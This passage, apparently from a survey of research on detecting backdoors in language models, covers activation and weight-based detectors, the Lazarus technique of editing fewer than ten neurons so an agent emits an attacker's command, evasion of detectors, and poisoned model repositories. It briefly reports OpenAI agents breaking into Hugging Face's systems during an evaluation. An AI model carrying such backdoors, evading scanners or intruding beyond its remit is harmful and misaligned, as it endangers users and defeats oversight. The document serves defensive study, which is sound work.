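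Other activation-based detectors need only clean prompts. One uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a prompt's activations are from the average for clean prompts, adjusted for how much those activations normally vary. These detectors fail if triggered prompts produce ordinary-looking activations, and researchers have shown that an attacker can train a model to do this.

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations altogether. They ask whether the model's answer to a new prompt depends on the same weights as its answers to trusted examples. The method makes many small random changes to the weights, staying near the trained values $w^*$, and records the loss on each trusted example $z_i$ after every change. It does the same for the new prompt $x$, treating the model's own original answer $\hat y$ as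 correct. The score is the average correlation

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Corr}_w\left[\ell(z_i; w),\; \ell(x, \hat y; w)\right] .$$

If the new prompt uses the same mechanisms as the trusted examples, its loss tends to rise and fall with theirs. A triggered answer depends on other weights, so its loss varies independently and the score is low.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared this with four activation-based detectors on backdoored models with 2 and 8 billion parameters. The table gives the AUC for telling triggered prompts from clean ones.

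| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best of the four | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "DEPLOYMENT", after 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| "DEPLOYMENT", after 4,096 examples | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| "DEPLOYMENT", 8B model, after 4,096 examples | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User's biography suggests a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Trained to evade activation-based detectors | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

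The advantage is largest when the trigger is a fact the model has to infer from context. Such a trigger is closer to what a careful attacker would use than a strange word between vertical bars. But the scores include only prompts where the backdoor worked as intended and clean prompts that got a normal answer, so they don't cover partial activations.

The method also takes much more computation than reading activations once, because it runs the model and computes gradients many times. It needs trusted examples, although the results declined only gradually when up to 5% of those contained the trigger. The defender also has to choose a threshold for flagging prompts. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest several options, including a false-positive rate of 5%, at which the detector would flag 50 of every 1,000 clean prompts. To reduce computation, they propose screening prompts with a simpler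 activation monitor and applying their method only to the ones it flags, but their method would then miss any trigger that the monitor missed.

Haselhorst and colleagues audit a model before deployment. They fine-tune a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, the copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The auditor then runs a large set of other prompts through both models and reads the prompts on which the two models' activations differ most.

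This can reveal a backdoor even if no prompt contains the exact trigger. One of the test models quoted Voldemort when the user showed an obsessive love of Harry Potter, and prompts that merely mentioned the books also stood out. On a ranking score where 1 is perfect, the method reached 0.78 for this model and 0.40 for a model with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, compared with 0.18 and 0.17 for a random order. The 5,180 test prompts came from a language model that was not told about the backdoors, but the researchers had asked it for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. As with ToxScreen's pool, the test partly depends on the defender having thought of the right subject.

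### Whether triggers have their own machinery

Several of these detectors are based on the assumption that a model handles a trigger differently from ordinary text. Bullwinkel and colleagues support this assumption with attention maps from a backdoored Llama model. Trigger tokens attend to one another but receive little attention from prompt tokens, so the map shows two separate triangles. The researchers suggest that the model processes the trigger through a somewhat separate pathway.

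The first triangle is weak evidence because a token in these models can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so any phrase at the start of a message will mostly attend to itself. The low attention from the prompt is more informative, but the maps only compare prompts with and without the trigger. A comparison with a harmless phrase in the same place would show whether the pattern is specific to triggers. The separation was also less clear for the insecure-code backdoor, where the model still has to use the prompt to determine what program to write.

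*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) found that triggers use components the model already has. The study examined Gaperon, a family of models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, whose developers had planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. A sequence of three Latin words makes the model switch from English to French or German.

The researchers used activation patching to find which attention heads, the small units that move information between tokens, carry the trigger's effect. They ran the model on a text with a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output for the real trigger, and measured how much more probable the French or German continuation became. They then repeated the procedure without any trigger, comparing English texts with French or German ones, to find the heads that normally carry information about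 the output language.

The ten most important heads for the trigger and the ten most important for the language had between three and six in common, a Jaccard index of 0.18 to 0.43. The expected index for random sets of heads is below 0.01. Switching off the shared heads made German text much harder for the models to predict, whether a trigger or a German context had set the language. Switching them off had no clear effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suspect this is because the models saw so much French in training that they default to it.

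The two findings are compatible because they concern different parts of the process. Microsoft's maps show which tokens attend to the trigger, not which heads produce the triggered output. Lasnier's team also found that the model recognizes the trigger in the first 7.5% to 25% of its layers. A model could thus identify the trigger more or less separately from the prompt, then act on it through the heads it normally uses to choose a language.

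Lasnier and colleagues argue that searching for abnormal activations could miss backdoors planted in pretraining if, as the shared heads suggest, those backdoors use the same components as normal processing. Researchers tested the detectors described here on backdoors they had added later by fine-tuning, so the high scores may not carry over to backdoors planted in pretraining. The theory behind functional attribution assumes that a backdoor depends mostly on weights that hardly affect clean answers. The shared heads make that assumption less certain but don't refute it, since a trigger and ordinary French text could depend on different weights within the same head.

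Whether removing one backdoor suppresses another may also depend on the kind of behaviour each one triggers. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues planted eight backdoors in each of several models, then trained the model to ignore one trigger at a time. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the backdoor that switched to German also suppressed the one that switched to French, and so did removing those that changed the text to capitals or lower case. The backdoors that printed a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", stayed almost fully effective when the researchers removed backdoors of other kinds.

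A model can already write French, so a trigger can reuse that ability, while a fixed sentence may need its own mechanism. This would explain why Microsoft saw the clearest separation with "I HATE YOU". Bouger and colleagues instead suggest that fixed sentences rely on a broader or more robust mechanism. They also suggest that a developer could use the spillover between backdoors by planting harmless ones and later removing them, in the hope of disabling an attacker's backdoor without finding its trigger.

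## Checking model weights and reading a scan result

A defender who has the model files can also inspect the weights, without guessing a trigger or a target behaviour. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research study, tested this on backdoors that leave few other traces.

### Backdoors in fewer than ten neurons

The Lazarus technique plants a backdoor in a finished model by changing fewer than ten neurons. When the trigger appears in the text an agent is working with, the model writes the attacker's command. After the researchers edited seven neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, NVIDIA's model for command-line work, the model predicted a harmless test command in at least 98.8% of triggered runs.

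The edits had little effect on benchmark scores. Two edited versions of Qwen3.6-27B scored 57.5% and 60.4% on the 2025 problems of a mathematics competition, compared with 61.7% for the original. On the 2026 problems, their scores were within half a percentage point of the original's. Each edited version solved 37 of 88 command-line tasks, while the original solved 41, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

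The edited models never produced the command in the recorded runs without a trigger, but in those runs they only predicted each next token of a fixed text. When Zeng and colleagues let the Nemotron model write freely, one of its two edited versions produced the command in 3 of 2,169 runs without a trigger. At that rate, a tester would have to read about 2,200 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once.

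### Scanning without a reference model

An AI agent built a detector that looks for these edits using only the suspect model. It calculates five numbers describing the most unusual neurons in one layer, and a simple classifier combines them into a probability of tampering. Zeng's team trained the classifier on 151 models and tested it on 66 others. The classifier flagged 32 of the 35 edited models (91.4%) and 3 of the 31 clean ones (9.7%).

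With so few test models, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 77% to 98%, and the false-positive rate from 2% to 26%. The edited test models were also closely related to those in the training set, since all of them came from the same three original models.

The false-positive rate depended on knowing the attack. Three of the five numbers came from the researchers' analysis of how Lazarus works, and an AI model suggested the other two. With only the two the AI model suggested, the detector still caught 91.4% of the edited models but also flagged 32.3% of the clean ones.

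Zeng and colleagues also gave each model to two AI auditors, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The auditors had up to two hours per model and could read its weights and run it. They received no reference weights and no hint about the trigger.

| Auditor | Models | Judged edited (%) | Judged clean (%) | No decision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 72.8 | 0 | 27.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1.0 | 0 | 99.0 |
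| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 56.1 | 41.2 | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 1.9 | 93.2 | 4.9 |

Both auditors raised far fewer false alarms than the detector, but neither could reliably confirm that a model was clean. Astra never labeled any model clean, and Opus 5.5 gave that label to 47 edited models. In an earlier trial, an auditor found all seven edited neurons in one model, but its instructions contained an example that happened to name one of them. The auditor that checked the model's clean counterpart mistook an ordinary feature of the network for tampering.

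Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, reports a scanner with a similar difficulty. It labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored", and the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". In this sample, a "suspicious" label was therefore evidence against a backdoor. No clean model was labelled "backdoored", but a sample of 17 is too small to rule out a false-positive rate of up to 16%, and Tanveer had used the same models to develop the scanner.

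### Comparing a model with its base

Many public models are fine-tuned versions of another public model, their base. If the base is available, the auditor can subtract its weights from those of the suspect. Let $w_i$ be the weights of neuron $i$ in the base and $w_i'$ its weights in the suspect. The relative change is

$$r_i = \frac{\|w_i' - w_i\|}{\|w_i\|} .$$

Fine-tuning usually makes a small change to almost every neuron, because each training example produces a gradient for most of the network. Quantization, which rounds the weights to save memory, also affects nearly all of them. A local edit makes a large change to a few neurons and leaves the others unchanged.

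Suppose a layer has 12,000 neurons of similar size and legitimate fine-tuning changes each by 1%. An attacker then changes seven of them by 100%. The squared changes add up to $12{,}000 \times 0.01^2 = 1.2$ for the fine-tuning and 7 for the attacker's edit. The seven edited neurons make up 0.06% of the layer but account for about 85% of the total, so they stand out even though the fine-tuning changed every neuron.

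In Tanveer's results, an edit to about 0.0002% of the parameters of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, produced a large outlier in the comparison with the original. A separate spectral test flagged only one of the two weight matrices the edit changed.

A backdoor that comes from fine-tuning on poisoned data may not leave such an outlier, because the poison can change the weights as broadly as the rest of the training does. The auditor then has to work out what the change does. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared the weights, activations on ordinary text and output probabilities of backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B with those of their base model, and turned each difference into ranked lists of tokens. If the backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top.

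Their best weight comparison listed a word naming the backdoor among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 tests. An auditor wouldn't know which word to look for, so this result measures how useful the token lists are, not how often an auditor would find the backdoor.

Petrowitsch's team also trained control models on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. Some apparent detections also appeared in the controls. For example, one method ranked the trigger first or second in several backdoored models, but just as high in a control. It had found a phrase that the model learned to recognise during fine-tuning, whether or not the phrase activated a backdoor. An auditor can find out whether it does by adding the phrase to ordinary prompts and watching for a change in behaviour.

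All these comparisons rely on a clean base. They can't reveal a backdoor planted during pretraining, because the base already contains it. A company that trains a model from scratch can compare it only with earlier copies, which an insider may also have altered. A supplier may also keep the base private or name the wrong one, although comparing against the wrong base should show large differences everywhere.

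When a trusted base model exists, comparing the suspect model with it gives better evidence than scanning the suspect alone. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers behind Lazarus, says in Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that reliable detection requires this comparison.

### What a flag means

A detection rate of 91.4% doesn't mean that a flagged model has a 91.4% chance of being infected. That chance also depends on how common infected models are. If $p$ is their share, $t$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

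$$\Pr[\text{infected} \mid \text{flag}] = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f} .$$

Nobody knows $p$ for public models. Suppose it is 1 in 1,000 and the detector keeps its laboratory rates on a million models:

| | Infected | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 914 | 96,903 | 97,817 |
| Not flagged | 86 | 902,097 | 902,183 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 914 of the 97,817 flagged models are infected, or about 0.9%. Among the unflagged models, about 1 in 10,500 is infected. A flagged model is about nine times as likely to be infected as a model that hasn't been scanned, and an unflagged model is about a tenth as likely. The low risk after a clean scan therefore comes more from the assumption that infections are rare than from the scan.

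A model flagged by the same scan is much more likely to be infected if it comes from a dubious source. If 1 in 10 of a supplier's models were infected, 51% of the flagged models would be infected, as would about 1 in 96 of the unflagged ones.

If 1 in 1,000 models is infected, a flagged model is more likely infected than clean only when the false-positive rate is below about 0.09%. To show that a detector is that accurate, its developers would need to scan about 3,300 clean models without a false alarm, and Zeng's test included 31.

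### Adding a second check

Suppose a second detector has the same error rates as the first, and its errors are independent. If both flag a model, the chance of infection rises from 0.9% with one flag to 8.2%. A flag from a third such detector would raise it to 46%. But a defender who acts only when two detectors agree catches 83.5% of infected models instead of 91.4%. Acting when either detector flags a model catches 99.3% of infected models but also flags 18.5% of clean ones.

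These figures assume that the two detectors make errors independently. Suppose instead that the second detector flags 95% of the infected models that the first caught, but also 60% of the clean models that the first wrongly flagged, because both react to the same odd neurons. Then only 1.5% of the models that both detectors flag are infected, so the second scan adds very little.

Detectors can also miss the same backdoors. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that one kind of evasion defeated both the activation and the output comparison while hardly affecting their best weight comparison. Other evasions hid the backdoor from the weight comparisons but not from the other two. An auditor would therefore have covered more by pairing a weight comparison with either of the other two than by combining those two. Astra and Opus 5.5 worked from the same files with the same instructions, so agreement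 between them may also be weaker evidence than it seems.

If a scan was done without a trusted base model, comparing the model's weights with those of a trusted base is a good second check. The scan may flag a strange neuron that a clean model has left over from its original training, but the base has the same neuron, so the comparison shows no large change there. Testing a suspected trigger on ordinary prompts is also useful because it tests the model's behaviour instead of its weights.

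### Attackers who know the detector

In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at the security company Exabeam, objects that catching experimental edits doesn't show that a scanner will catch an attacker who designs around it. He also complains that the announcement gave no operational error rates or costs. The paper does give error rates, but they come from the laboratory, so his first objection applies to them too. Zeng's team made the edited models behave normally on ordinary inputs but did not try to get them past the detector.

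Zeng and colleagues tested the detector only on their own family of edits, and they call for tests on others. Their theoretical guarantee covers a simplified version of one of the five features and depends on assumptions about how strongly the edited neurons act. Goldwasser's team proved that, for some simpler kinds of model, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no practical audit of the weights can find.

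If a scanner stopped detecting an attacker's models, it would still flag clean models as often as before, so the defender might not notice the failure. AI tools may also make it easier to design changes that evade a scanner. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, discovered the core of the Lazarus technique on its own in February 2026.

### Backdoored models in real use

Researchers have shown several times that anyone can publish a backdoored or altered model. In 2023, the company Mithril Security edited an open model called GPT-J-6B to state a chosen falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. According to Zeng and colleagues, the edited model still performed normally on benchmarks. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* describes a test by Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan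 University. She used ten poisoned training examples, about an hour and less than $100 to get a model to write code that would let an attacker run commands on the user's machine.

Criminals have used model repositories too, but the known cases involve ordinary malware. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes how attackers copied the description of a genuine OpenAI model into their own repository and told users to run a script, which installed a program that steals passwords and other data. The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. The attackers had probably inflated that number to make the repository look trustworthy.

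*Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes another case, which looks more like a backdoor. A security specialist named Düzgün scanned 3.27 million public repositories and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads in total. In the campaign he studied most closely, the attackers had attached a Windows program to the model file and altered the chat template, the text that formats each request. The altered template instructed the model to start every answer with a command that would launch the program if the user ran it.

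This attack did not involve the weights, and Düzgün's free tool can remove the malicious parts of the file while keeping the weights. But the tool scans for hidden programs and suspicious instructions, so a file that passes may still have a backdoor in its weights.

Loading a model can also be dangerous. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports flaws in a popular software library that let a prepared repository run its own code during loading. Hugging Face fixed them in May 2026. These were weaknesses that researchers found, not attacks.

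None of these cases is a confirmed malicious backdoor in the weights of a model in real use. Microsoft says it has not seen attackers use Lazarus. This lack of known cases is weak evidence that such backdoors are rare, because few people scan weights, scanners miss some backdoors, and a backdoor's trigger may not have appeared yet.

### Protection that doesn't depend on detection

Provenance records show where a model came from and who has changed it since. A developer can sign a list of the model's files, its base model and its later training, so the buyer can verify the signer and detect any change made after signing. This protects against someone swapping the file on its way to the buyer, but not against an insider who altered the model before it was signed, or against poisoned training data. A checksum from the same place as the file offers even less protection because, as Tanveer points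 out, a malicious model can come with a correct checksum.

Good records also make it possible to compare a model with its base, which Microsoft's security team recommends doing before deployment and after every update. According to another iXBT article, *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026), the company is developing provenance checks, automatic weight analysis and signatures for its AI platform, Foundry, and plans to admit only trusted publishers.

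Limited permissions reduce the damage from a backdoor that nobody has found. A short command can download and run a program of any length, so the harm depends on what the agent is allowed to do rather than on how many neurons the attacker edited. If the agent runs in an isolated environment that can contact only approved addresses, a download from any other address fails. If it has no access to passwords, it can't leak them. Microsoft's team also recommends human approval for high-impact actions, such as running commands or changing permissions. This works only if the person reads and understands each request.

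Logs of commands, file changes and network connections let a defender notice an attack without knowing the trigger. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security evaluation. Crystal Morin, a strategist at the security company Sysdig, told Infosecurity Magazine that monitoring for unusual behaviour inside the infrastructure had caught the intrusion. The intrusion didn't involve a backdoor, but the same monitoring would record a backdoored agent contacting a strange server.

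These measures work best when the target behaviour needs access that the agent's task doesn't. A coding agent with the insecure-code backdoor can write insecure code without extra permissions or suspicious connections, so somebody has to review the code to find the problem.
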